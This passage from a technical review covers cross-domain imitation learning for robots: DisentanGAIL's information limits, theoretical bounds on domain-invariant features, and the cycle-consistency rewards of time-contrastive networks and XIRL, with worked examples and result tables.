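Cetin and Celiktutan's method, DisentanGAIL, has two limits. The first requires that the features of a frame, whether from the demonstrations or the learner's own attempts, carry less than 1 bit of information about the domain (0.99 in practice). With equal numbers of frames from each side, a full bit would identify the domain with certainty, and the expert classifier could rely on that alone. Below 1 bit, information about progress can still improve its classifications. In the toy case, the second digit carries about 0.2 bits about the domain, well below the limit.

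This limit is loose, since features that identify the domain of 99.9% of frames would also satisfy it. The second limit is much tighter, at 0.001 bits, and applies to task-free videos in which both agents act at random. It relies on the assumption that random behaviour makes about the same progress in both domains. If so, any difference between the two sets of videos comes from the domain rather than from progress, and training can safely remove it. In the toy case, this limit rules out the first digit and keeps the second.

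The assumption can fail, as marginal matching can in general. A long stick moving at random will probably knock more blocks into the zone than a small gripper, and the limit would then penalise a feature that counts blocks.

To apply either limit, the program has to measure the information. Cetin and Celiktutan use a statistics network T, which takes a feature vector z and a domain label d and outputs a number. They train it on true pairs and on pairs that combine features and labels at random, using the inequality

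I(z; d) ≥ E_true[T(z, d)] − log E_random[exp T(z, d)].

The best T would make the two sides equal, so training T to maximise the right-hand side gives an estimate of the information. The program then adjusts the penalties on the features to keep the estimates within the limits. For the demonstrations, it multiplies the penalty by 1.5 when the estimate is above 0.99 and divides it by 1.5 when the estimate is below half that value.

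The formula gives a lower bound, but enforcing a ceiling requires an upper bound. If T is too small or gets stuck, the estimate is too low. Because the features are trained against this estimate, they can drift towards an encoding of the domain that T does not detect but the expert classifier can still use. Cetin and Celiktutan call this domain information disguising.

One remedy is to train two statistics networks independently and take the larger estimate, so that information hidden in the features would have to escape detection by both. The other is spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the expert classifier's output can change with its input and so makes finely hidden information harder to use. When body and appearance both changed, removing both remedies lowered the score from 0.860 to 0.763 on a reaching arm and from 0.918 to 0.750 on a pendulum, where 0 is random behaviour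 and 1 is the expert's performance. When only the pendulum's body changed, removing them made almost no difference.

Third-person imitation can have the same problem. Even if its domain classifier is right only half the time, a larger classifier might still be able to identify the domain.

### Results for appearance and for bodies

Cetin and Celiktutan's first experiments used an arm with two or three links and a pendulum with one or two. They changed how the arm looked by tilting the camera 14.1 degrees, and they changed the pendulum's colour. The table uses the same 0-to-1 scale.

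| Method | Arm: body | Arm: appearance | Arm: both | Pendulum: body | Pendulum: appearance | Pendulum: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.941 | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.954 | 0.894 | 0.918 |
| DisentanGAIL without task-free videos | 0.847 | 0.586 | 0.578 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.887 |
| Domain confusion loss in the same system | 0.867 | 0.550 | 0.523 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.786 |
| Original third-person imitation | 0.185 | 0.278 | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.309 | 0.254 |
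| No limit on domain information | 0.290 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.682 |

The first and third rows give the fairest comparison because those systems differ mainly in how they restrict the information. The original method also used an older reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs more experience. With five times as much experience, it reached 0.626 on the arm with both changes. Each score is the best performance so far, averaged over five runs, so it does not drop if a policy later gets worse.

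Removing the task-free videos lowered the score most when the arm's appearance changed, from 0.885 to 0.586. This fits the toy case, in which only the tighter limit fully rules out the digit that marks the domain.

Cetin and Celiktutan also tried much tighter limits on the demonstrations. At 0.01 bits, close to the limit of zero they had argued against, the score with both changes fell to 0.576 on the arm and 0.630 on the pendulum. At 0.25 bits, it was still 0.848 on the arm, but 0.720 on the pendulum.

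On harder tasks, DisentanGAIL scored 0.901 at pushing an object and 0.921 at striking a ball, with arms whose segments differed in size and colour. The original third-person imitation method scored about zero on pushing. The newer system scored 0.747 with the domain confusion loss, so most of the improvement on that task came from the rest of the system. DisentanGAIL did less well at locomotion, scoring 0.749 when a one-legged hopper gained an extra thigh joint and 0.712 when a running "half-cheetah" had its feet fixed in place. Pushing and striking have an end state that both bodies can reach. Cetin and Celiktutan suspect that locomotion scores were lower because locomotion depends on a continuous series of actions, so a change of body makes it less clear which movements deserve the reward.

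### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIFF-IL, which still learns a reward. DIFF-IL first aligns individual frames by training an encoder against a domain discriminator. A separate decoder for each domain rebuilds the image from the features, which discourages the encoder from discarding the agent's pose. A second discriminator then works on sequences of four frames, because speed or step length can identify a body even when no single frame does. DisentanGAIL applies its limits to one frame at a time, so it could miss such differences.

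DIFF-IL's reward also depends on when a frame occurs. Frames from the expert's run get a label that rises from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end, and all other frames from the demonstrator's domain get 0. One network learns to predict this label and another learns to recognise expert sequences, and the reward increases with the product of their outputs. Without the time label, almost any behaviour that differs from random can be mistaken for the expert's. The label measures progress by elapsed time in the demonstration, which suits running forwards better than fetching blocks one at a time.

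Kim and colleagues tested much larger changes of body, using three simulated runners (walker, cheetah and hopper) with different joints and motor commands. Scores are based on forward speed. When a cheetah learned from a walker, DIFF-IL scored 4.54, third-person imitation 1.38 and DisentanGAIL 0.06. On the other five pairings, DIFF-IL scored between 1.04 and 2.84, while neither older method scored above 0.50. DisentanGAIL's success with a cheetah whose feet are fixed is therefore weak evidence that it can learn from a different kind of runner.

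DIFF-IL's reward still depended on the demonstrator's body. A cheetah that learned from the hopper scored 2.32, about half its score after learning from the walker. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hopper's limited top speed, which the learners inherited. The task was to run as fast as possible, but the reward favoured running at about the hopper's top speed.

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, also learn a reward but don't use domain confusion. They translate the learner's images into the demonstrator's domain and reward the learner when a video model trained on the expert assigns those images a high likelihood. For comparison, they reimplemented third-person imitation with DreamerV3, a stronger and more recent reinforcement learning algorithm. Its learning curves were unstable, and it settled into a local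 optimum so early that they stopped training after 5 million steps instead of 10 million. This suggests that replacing the old reinforcement learning algorithm is not enough to make the method reliable, although the result comes from researchers proposing a competing method, is averaged over only three runs, and uses policies that had to learn from raw images.

Other papers that build on this idea use it to train policies. *In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient reversal with λ = 0.1 to a humanoid robot policy trained on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot data. A small classifier could tell human from robot features every time without gradient reversal, but was close to guessing with it. On a pouring task for which the policy had a single robot demonstration, successes rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

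In *AdvDex*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found larger gains with a policy trained on human and robot data for a robot with dexterous hands. Over 20 trials per task, gradient reversal raised success from 15% to 50% with unseen objects and from 30% to 60% in an unseen environment. Their domain classifier receives the hand's joint state along with the image features, so image features that only repeat joint information don't improve its predictions. This is a step towards conditional matching, although it conditions on the hand's pose rather than task progress. If the joint state alone identifies the body, however, the classifier can be accurate with little input from the image features, and gradient reversal may then do little to remove information about the body from them.

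*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) also trains a policy, using a loss that compares the learner's actions with the expert's. Such results only partly carry over to rewards. Cai and Zhao's teams had recorded actions for both humans and robots, and training the features to predict those actions keeps task information in them for both. A reward learned by third-person imitation, however, has examples of success only in the demonstrator's domain.

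### When to use it, and how to tell that it is failing

Domain confusion suits a change of camera or colour, or a modest change of body, when it is not known which frames in the two domains correspond. It needs failed or task-free videos from the demonstrator's domain and enough robot time to train the reward and policy together. The features are trained partly on the target robot's own frames, so that robot is not a held-out embodiment, and a third robot would need new training.

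If matching frames are available, a simpler method may work better. *UniLatent* (2026) describes a policy-learning method that renders two robot arms in simulation with their grippers in the same pose. It then trains one arm's image encoder to reproduce the features that a fixed encoder gives for the other arm. Policies trained on one arm succeeded in 76.0% of simulated trials on two others, compared with 44.5% for the best image-translation method. The method requires simulation models of both robots, and all the arms tested had similar two-fingered grippers. Matching frames would be harder to define for a human demonstrator or a very different gripper.

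Two measurements during training help in choosing λ: how often the domain classifier is right, and how well the expert classifier separates successes from failures within the demonstrator's domain. If the domain classifier stays accurate, λ is probably too low. If both classifiers are close to chance, the features have probably lost information about the task as well, and λ is too high. The goal is a domain classifier at chance and an expert classifier that works. However, the same results can occur when the features still contain domain information in a form the domain classifier doesn't detect, so a new classifier should also be trained to predict the domain from the finished features.

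Another check is to take a few of the learner's frames and find the demonstrator's frames with the closest features. When Cetin and Celiktutan did this for the reaching arm, the matched frames had the tip in the same place even when the links pointed in different directions. With the domain confusion loss on the pushing task, the matched frames did not consistently have the object in the same place, and the matching seemed to depend on the arm's appearance instead. In the block task, a gripper frame with two blocks delivered should match a stick frame with two blocks delivered, if the stick's videos contain one. If it matches a frame that only has the stick in the same corner of the workspace, the gripper will probably earn reward for going to that corner.

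## Why matching features across bodies does not guarantee matching progress

Even if a domain classifier does no better than chance, frames with matching features may come from different stages of the task. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the features match perfectly, yet a classifier that is always right in one domain is always wrong in the other.

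### Matched features that reverse the task

Each input in the example is a single number x with a label of 0 or 1. In the first domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −1/2. In the second domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. The task is easy before any matching, because a rule that outputs 1 when x is between −1/2 and 3/2 is right in both domains.

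Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every number from the first domain and subtracts 1 from every number from the second. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so a feature doesn't reveal which domain it came from. But a feature of 0.9 came from either −0.1 in the first domain, where the label is 1, or 1.9 in the second, where the label is 0. The labels disagree like this across the whole interval. Whatever a classifier outputs for a given feature, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two domains sum to 1.

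Suppose a person slides a cup across a table from left to right, and a robot facing the other way slides one from right to left. The feature is the cup's horizontal position in the image, scaled from 0 to 1. Both cups move at a steady speed, so the feature has exactly the same distribution for the person and the robot. But at 0.9, the person is nearly done and the robot has barely started. A reward equal to the feature correctly measures the person's progress, but it gives the robot the most reward for leaving the cup where it started.

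The distance the cup has travelled would match just as well and would give the right reward, but nothing in training favours it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) illustrates this with two features that both match across domains and both predict the labels perfectly in the first domain. In the second domain, one feature is always right and the other is always wrong. No method can tell which feature is right without labels from the second domain.

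Zhao and colleagues also proved what would be enough. In terms of a demonstrator and a robot, the error on the robot's frames is at most the sum of:

- the error on the demonstrator's frames;
- the distance between the two feature distributions;
- the average disagreement between the correct labels for the same feature in the two domains.

Domain confusion acts on the first two, which a researcher can measure without labelling any robot frames. Measuring the third requires robot labels, and in the cup example it is 1.

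### A lower bound on the error

The cup example is contrived, but Zhao and colleagues proved that matching must also cause errors whenever the two domains contain different proportions of each label. Write ε_D and ε_R for a classifier's error rates on the demonstrator's and the robot's frames, Y_D and Y_R for the distributions of the true labels, and Z_D and Z_R for the distributions of the features. Then

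ε_D + ε_R ≥ ½ [d(Y_D, Y_R) − d(Z_D, Z_R)]²,

provided the labels are at least as far apart as the features. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it for distributions P and Q, take their average M, then take the square root of ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all outcomes.

If Ŷ denotes the classifier's predictions, the triangle inequality gives d(Y_D, Y_R) ≤ d(Y_D, Ŷ_D) + d(Ŷ_D, Ŷ_R) + d(Ŷ_R, Y_R), where d is the distance used in the bound. The middle term is at most the distance between the features, because computing a prediction from the features cannot add information about the domain. Each outer term is at most the square root of that domain's error rate. So √ε_D + √ε_R is at least the label distance minus the feature distance. Since √ε_D + √ε_R is at most √(2(ε_D + ε_R)), squaring and halving gives the lower bound on ε_D + ε_R.

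Suppose half the demonstration frames show success, only 5% of the robot's frames do, and the features match perfectly. The average success rate is 27.5%. The two KL terms are 0.163 and 0.247. Their mean is 0.205, and the label distance is the square root of that, 0.453. The bound on the joint error is half the mean, or about 0.10. These figures follow the paper in using base-2 logarithms, which give the divergence a maximum of 1. With natural logarithms, the bound would be 0.07.

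The true error is much higher. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a simpler and tighter bound while studying fairness between groups of people. If the features match, the classifier must predict success at the same rate, p, for both bodies. Its error is at least |0.5 − p| on the demonstrator and at least |p − 0.05| on the robot, so the two errors sum to at least 0.45.

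*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the classifier is perfect on the demonstrator, all of that error falls on the robot. Out of 1,000 robot frames, 50 show success, but the classifier has to label 500 as successes. At least 450 of those 500 rewarded frames, or nine in ten, are failures.

Neither bound detects the reversed cup. Half the frames in each domain have label 1, so the label distance and the difference in success rates are both zero. The bounds therefore allow a joint error of zero, although the actual joint error is 1. They measure only whether the label proportions differ, so equal proportions remove one cause of error but don't show that the encoder has paired the right frames.

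Giving each body its own encoder doesn't avoid the bound either, because Zhao and colleagues proved that it also holds for separate encoders, as long as they share a classifier.

### Why progress is usually unequal

A robot in training fails at first, while many of the demonstrations succeed. If half the demonstrations succeed and the robot never does, the joint error is at least 0.5. This minimum falls to zero as the robot's success rate rises to 50%. Matching therefore does the most harm early in training, as in DisentanGAIL's toy case.

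Skilled robots can have the same problem, because different bodies spend different amounts of time in each phase. Suppose a person takes 2 seconds to reach for a cup, 1 to grasp it and 2 to carry it, while a cautious robot takes 4, 12 and 4. Both succeed every time, but grasping fills 20% of the person's frames and 60% of the robot's. If the features match, any classifier that detects grasping from them must have a joint error of at least 0.4.

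This cause of mismatch is absent when two cameras record the same run, because both videos contain the same mix of progress levels. It can occur when a demonstrator is filmed from one angle and an unskilled learner from another, even if their bodies are identical.

Rewards are often continuous scores instead of yes-or-no labels, but the same argument applies. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves that if a predictor's scores have the same distribution in both groups, its mean absolute errors on the two groups sum to at least the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions of true scores. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the true scores in one group must move to reproduce the distribution in the other. It is at least the difference between the two groups' average true scores.

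This bound can be positive even when average progress is the same for both bodies. In the earlier block example, the long stick's frames show zero or three blocks in the zone equally often, and the gripper's show zero, one, two, or three equally often, so average progress is 1/2 for both. Turning the gripper's distribution of scores into the stick's requires moving a quarter of the scores from 1/3 to 0 and another quarter from 2/3 to 1. The distance is therefore 1/6, so matched scores must have a joint error of at least 1/6.

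A reward function can reach that minimum if it is perfect for the stick and gives the gripper 0 for delivering zero or one block and 1 for delivering two or three. It never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, but a gripper that has delivered two blocks gets no extra reward for delivering the third.

### Support and lost information

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the frequencies is often unnecessary, and that support, the set of inputs that can occur, matters more. If everything the robot does also occurs in the demonstrations, a reward that is accurate on all of the demonstrations can also be accurate on the robot's frames, even when the frequencies are very different.

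The long stick's videos fail this condition in the block example. They have no frames with one or two blocks delivered, so the gripper's intermediate frames have no correct match, and exact matching pairs them with the wrong frames. The short stick's demonstrations would supply the missing frames, because that stick moves blocks one at a time.

An encoder can also create errors by discarding information. Suppose it gives the same features to a block just inside the zone and a block just outside. If the block is inside in nine in ten of the demonstration frames with those features, the best prediction from them is "inside". If the block is inside in only one in ten of the robot's frames with the same features, that prediction is wrong nine times in ten. Success depended on the image in the same way for both bodies until the encoder merged the two cases.

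An invertible encoder, whose features are enough to recover the original image, would avoid this. But it would also keep the body's appearance, so the features of two bodies with no images in common could not overlap. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest training a decoder to rebuild the input, which encourages the encoder to be nearly invertible.

DIFF-IL's separate decoders for each domain do something similar, but they would not catch the reversal in Zhao and colleagues' example. One decoder could subtract 1 and the other add 1, and both would recover every input exactly.

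In Johansson and colleagues' experiments, the features kept most of the information needed to identify the digits. They trained the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), an image classifier that uses domain confusion, on labelled handwritten digits and on unlabelled images from which they removed more and more of the digit classes. Its accuracy on the unlabelled images fell steadily as the class proportions diverged. But when they froze the features and fitted a new classifier to labels from those images, it was nearly as accurate as a network trained on those labels throughout, so most of the loss came from how the original classifier mapped features to digits.

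### Repairs and what they assume

An alternative to matching features across all labels at once is to match them separately for each label. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the condition this aims to achieve generalized label shift. It holds when, for every label y, the features Z have the same distribution given y in both domains, even if y is more common in one. Here the label is progress, so conditional matching means matching the features separately at each level of progress.

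Under this condition, the classifier's error rate on the robot's frames can't exceed its error rate on whichever label it gets wrong more often in the demonstrations. If it misclassifies at most 5% of successes and 5% of failures in the demonstrations, it misclassifies at most 5% of the robot's frames, whatever the robot's success rate.

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that when label proportions differ, conditional and marginal matching exclude each other unless the features have lost some of their ability to distinguish labels. The marginal distribution is a mixture of the conditional distributions for each label, weighted by the label proportions. If the conditional distributions match but the proportions differ, the marginal distributions generally differ too, so the designer of a method has to choose which kind to match.

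Conditional matching would be straightforward if the robot's frames had labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues avoid the need for them by reweighting the demonstrations. Each label's weight is its frequency for the robot divided by its frequency for the demonstrator. If the robot succeeds 5% of the time and the demonstrator 50%, successes get a weight of 0.1 and failures 1.9. Matching the robot's features to the reweighted demonstrations no longer forces failures to look like successes. Reweighting automatically achieves the same effect as adding the right number of failed demonstrations by hand.

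The robot's success rate is unknown, so the method estimates it by correcting the classifier's labels for its error rates. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures in the demonstrations, and labels 14% of the robot's frames as successes. If its error rates are the same on the robot, the true success rate s satisfies 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.14, which gives 5%. The method repeats this calculation during training, and on a robot it would have to keep doing so as the policy improves.

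Its assumptions are demanding:

- The estimate is correct only if conditional matching already holds, although conditional matching is what the weights are meant to achieve.
- The classifier's errors must distinguish the labels well enough for the equations to have a single solution.
- For reweighted matching to guarantee conditional matching, each label's features must occupy their own region, and it must be the same region for both bodies.

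The reversed cup violates the last of these. Both success rates are 50%, so all the weights are 1 and the method reduces to ordinary matching. The estimates can also be noisy. *ELSA* (Tian, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) notes that traditional corrections either have large estimation errors or need cumbersome calibration, and proposes solving a set of linear equations instead. Its method assumes that inputs with the same label already have the same distribution in both domains, which is false for raw images of a hand and a gripper.

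Some methods give the domain classifier the predicted label along with the features. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that this enforces a weak form of conditional matching. They also proved that the lower bound still applies when the predictions and features together match perfectly, because the predicted labels can be wrong in a way that produces the match.

Wu and colleagues relax the matching instead. Their loss is zero as long as no feature is more than 1 + β times as common for the robot as for the demonstrator. If the robot succeeds 5% of the time and the demonstrator 50%, failures are 1.9 times as common for the robot, so perfect classification needs a β of at least 0.9. The robot's frames must then resemble something in the demonstrations but need not cover everything in them, so an unskilled robot can match only the demonstrator's failures. A larger β also allows more wrong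 pairings.

A few labelled videos of the target robot address the cause more directly. They can be used to estimate the robot's success rate, to fit a new reward to frozen features, as in Johansson and colleagues' digit experiment, and to detect a reversed feature, which unlabelled video cannot do. If the robot can't yet do the task, a person can put the blocks in the zone and film the gripper beside them. The labelled frames should show the gripper in many positions and at every stage of the task, or the new reward may learn to recognise the staging instead of progress.

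### From classifiers to rewards

The lower bounds hold no matter how the classifier was trained, so they also apply to a reward classifier. Luo and Ren's guarantee for reweighting also covers continuous scores if the loss is bounded. But the bounds and the guarantee both concern average error on a fixed set of frames, and that error imperfectly predicts what a robot will learn.

A large error is sometimes harmless, as with the earlier bonus for having the long stick in view, which could be any size without changing the best policy in episodes of fixed length. But when successes are rare, even a small error can be misleading. If the classifier with 5% error on each label is given 2,000 robot frames, of which 100 show success, it rewards 95 of the successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so half the rewarded frames are failures.

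The larger difference is that a policy changes which frames occur. Suppose a reward is wrong on 1% of the robot's early frames because the gripper hides a block from the camera and the reward scores the block as delivered. A classifier with these errors would have a 1% error rate, but a robot trained on this reward can learn to hold the gripper there, making the reward wrong on almost every frame. This is reward exploitation, and a low average error before training doesn't rule it out.

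Methods that retrain the reward alongside the policy, such as third-person imitation, are partly protected because the new frames enter the training data labelled as non-expert. A frozen reward is not corrected in this way. In both cases, the reward must be accurate on frames the policy will reach later, and the theorems guarantee this only if those frames meet the same assumptions.

### When matching helps anyway

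Matching often improves accuracy in practice, even when the theory allows it to fail. Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the training images for half of the classes in several image datasets, so that the class proportions differed. DANN was still more accurate than a network with no matching, with 83.2% against 75.7% on digits and 51.8% against 51.3% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects. Reweighting raised the Office-Home figure to 57.6%, and using the true proportions raised it to 60.9%. Matching can help despite the lower bounds because they limit only the best possible result, and a network with no matching may be far from that.

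Wu and colleagues tested the effect of unequal proportions more directly. They trained on all ten digits from one handwriting dataset and tested on another, sometimes keeping only half the digits in the second dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with β = 4 for the relaxed version.

| Transfer | Digits in the new dataset | No matching | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
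| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

Exact matching helped in both cases with all ten digits but hurt in three of the four cases with half the digits. Relaxed matching beat no matching in every row, though sometimes just slightly. These are image classification results, so they are only indirect evidence about robots.

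Matching should therefore work best when the demonstrator's and the robot's frames contain a similar mix of progress. Something must also make frames that show the same progress pair up. Wu and colleagues give one such condition. Suppose the robot's images form connected groups, each with a single label, and each group overlaps the demonstrator's images with that label. If a gap separates the "success" and "failure" regions of feature space, a continuous encoder cannot split a group between them. With relaxed matching and no error on the demonstrations, this guarantees no error on the robot's images.

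A camera that moves gradually from the demonstrator's viewpoint to the robot's could supply the connecting images. No such images exist between a human hand and a metal gripper unless someone creates them. In video, the frames just before and just after success are also connected, so the guarantee requires leaving out the frames near that boundary.

The length of training also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, DANN's accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while its accuracy on the original dataset kept improving. Stopping near the peak would have kept most of the benefit, but finding the peak requires labels from the new domain. For a robot, a small labelled set covering several stages of the task would be enough to find it, provided the set is kept out of training.

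## Aligning videos of different bodies by task progress

Matching features across bodies gives a useful reward only if the paired frames come from the same stage of the task. When two cameras film the same run, frames recorded at the same moment show the same progress, so they can be paired by time. Videos of two different bodies aren't synchronized, but they often show the same stages in the same order, and that order can help to pair their frames.

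### Two cameras that share a clock

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an image encoder on synchronised videos from two cameras. Each training example has three frames. The anchor comes from one camera, the positive is what the other camera saw at the same moment, and the negative comes from a different moment in the same recording. The encoder f learns to satisfy

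‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²,

where α is a fixed margin. The positive may look very different from the anchor, while the negative may look almost the same. The encoder therefore has to ignore the camera angle and respond to whatever changed between the two moments, such as the level of liquid in a cup.

Sermanet and colleagues also trained a version with one camera, which takes its positive from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and its negative from further away in the same video, so training never pairs two views of the same moment. After training on about 11 minutes of people pouring drinks, it recognised details such as whether a hand was touching the bottle almost as well as the two-camera version, with an average error of 24.3% against 21.4%. It was much worse at matching frames between two videos, missing the correct position by 25.8% on average, against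 18.8% with two cameras and 28.1% for random guesses.

A reward that compares a robot's video with a human's depends on that correspondence. Sermanet and colleagues used one human video to teach a real seven-jointed arm to pour beads. At each step, they rewarded the arm for being close, in feature space, to the human's frame at the same step. The arm was pouring consistently after 10 rounds of 10 attempts with the two-camera features, but it failed with the single-camera features.

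About 20 minutes of the encoder's training video showed robot arms handling cups, so the arm was not a held-out embodiment. The researchers found these clips important. Although nothing in the loss pairs a hand with a gripper, training one encoder on both produced that correspondence, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

The encoder was also only partly invariant to viewpoint. In a separate experiment on copying human poses, it was trained on views from 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Its error rose at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, but stayed below that of a model trained only on human-labelled poses.

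### Two robots that share a task

*Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) pairs the states of two different robots that have both learned an easy task, such as reaching for a target. An encoder for each robot learns to give paired states similar features. A decoder for each robot must also rebuild its state from the features, because otherwise the encoders could match perfectly by always outputting zero. Once one robot has learned a harder task, the other gets an extra reward for matching the first robot's features at every time step.

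In simulation, a four-link arm learned to press a button with guidance from a three-link arm, and succeeded almost every time after 7 rounds of training. Without this guidance, it never succeeded in 75 rounds.

The weak point is how states are paired. The simplest version pairs states from the same time step, which assumes both robots work at the same rate. Another version repeatedly re-pairs them with dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to fit the other. Even then, the extra reward compares the robots step by step, so it suits two arms of similar speed better than a long stick and a gripper.

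### XIRL, step by step

Zakka and colleagues' method, XIRL, needs neither paired frames nor synchronized videos. It uses a training signal that Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues developed in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) to align videos of people pouring drinks or playing sport. The idea is that if a frame's nearest neighbour in a second video is its counterpart, then that counterpart's nearest neighbour in the first video should be the original frame.

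An ordinary nearest neighbour is no use for training, because it jumps from one frame to another instead of changing smoothly. XIRL uses a weighted average instead:

1. Sample videos from all the bodies, without labels for the bodies, and compute an embedding (a list of 32 numbers) for each of 40 evenly spaced frames per video.
2. Pick frame t of one video, with embedding xₜ. Compute its soft nearest neighbour in another video, ỹ = Σ αₖyₖ, where the weight αₖ is proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − yₖ‖²) and the weights sum to one.
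3. Cycle back to the first video. The probability βₖ of landing on frame k is proportional to exp(−‖ỹ − xₖ‖²).
4. Compute the expected landing frame, μ = Σ kβₖ. The loss for this cycle is (μ − t)².
5. Average the loss over many frames and pairs of videos, and update the encoder to reduce it.

After training, the encoder is frozen. The goal embedding g is the average embedding of the last frame of every demonstration, and the reward for a new image s is

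r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ is the encoder and κ is the average distance from the demonstrations' first frames to the goal. The reward does not depend on the time step or on any particular demonstration, so a robot can take its own route at its own speed.

### A cycle worked by hand

For example, one video might have three frames, numbered 0, 1 and 2, whose embeddings are also 0, 1 and 2. A second video might have two frames, with embeddings 0 and 2, perhaps because its demonstrator skipped the middle stage.

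Frame 1 is equally close to both frames of the second video, so each gets a weight of one half and the soft neighbour is 1. Cycling back to the first video gives its three frames probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The expected landing frame is exactly 1, so the loss is zero. The second video has no counterpart for frame 1, but the average of its two frames serves as one.

For frame 0, the weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the soft neighbour is 0.036. The return probabilities are 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01, so the expected landing frame is 0.31 and the loss is 0.095. By symmetry, frame 2 has the same loss. The first row of the table shows these results, and the other rows show results for different embeddings.

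| First video | Second video | Landing frame from 0 | From 1 | From 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.064 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 0, 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.000 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.69 | 0.064 |

Constant embeddings have about ten times the loss of the first row, because every cycle ends in the middle of the video. XIRL therefore doesn't need the decoders that Gupta and colleagues used to keep embeddings from becoming constant.

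Spreading the embeddings out, as in the third row, removes almost all the loss but makes the middle frame's match fragile. If that frame's embedding were 9 instead of 10, its soft neighbour would be almost exactly 0 and the cycle would end at frame 0.

With the embeddings in the first row, g and κ are both 2, so the three frames have rewards of −2, −0.5 and 0. The middle frame is halfway to the goal in embedding space but three-quarters of the way in reward. The rewards are in the right order here, but their values are not percentages of the task completed.

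### What the loss leaves open

The loss does not depend on what the embeddings measure. It would be the same if the numbers in the first row were how far each demonstrator's arm has retracted from the table, instead of how many blocks it has delivered. Any visible cue that rises steadily and covers the same range in every video will satisfy the loss. A robot trained on the resulting reward could earn the maximum by retracting its arm without touching a block.

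More varied bodies can rule out some of these cues. A long stick's height in the image rises steadily during its single sweep, so height would work as an embedding if every demonstrator swept once. But a short stick that goes back for each block passes the same height several times. If the encoder used only height, frames from different trips would get the same embedding, and the cycle would often return to the wrong frame. Varied bodies would not rule out a cue that every demonstrator shares, such as retracting the arm at the end.

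Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that reversing the second video doesn't change the loss. The soft neighbour is an average over all the video's frames, so their order doesn't matter. The loss is also unchanged for cycles that start in the reversed video. In the earlier example of cups sliding in opposite directions, horizontal position can therefore satisfy the loss just as well as distance travelled can. In the table's example, the two final embeddings would be 2 and 0, and their average, 1, would give the highest reward to the halfway point. The final embeddings are less likely to differ like this when the finished task looks much the same on every body, since a shared encoder tends to give similar images similar embeddings.

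Kendall's tau, which Dwibedi and colleagues used to measure alignment, would detect the reversal. It takes pairs of frames from one video, finds their nearest neighbours in another, and checks whether those neighbours are in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect alignment and −1 means reversed alignment. It needs no labels, but it assumes that no frames repeat, so pauses and periodic movements make it less reliable.

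Pauses also affect training. Suppose a slow gripper spends 24 of its 40 sampled frames grasping a block, and the encoder gives all 24 the same embedding. Every cycle that starts from one of these frames then lands at the same point, which is off by about 7 frames on average (a mean squared error of at least 48). The encoder can reduce this error by encoding anything that changes during the pause, such as a slight drift of the arm, even though the task has not advanced.

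The squared-error loss has another weakness. With constant embeddings, the cycle from frame 1 has zero loss even though it is equally likely to land on any of the three frames. Dwibedi and colleagues' preferred loss also penalises a spread-out landing distribution, which raised Kendall's tau from 0.61 to 0.85 on pouring videos. Zakka and colleagues used the plain squared error in XIRL. The pouring result may not carry over to their task, but it is worth trying both losses when building on XIRL.

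### Held-out bodies in the block task

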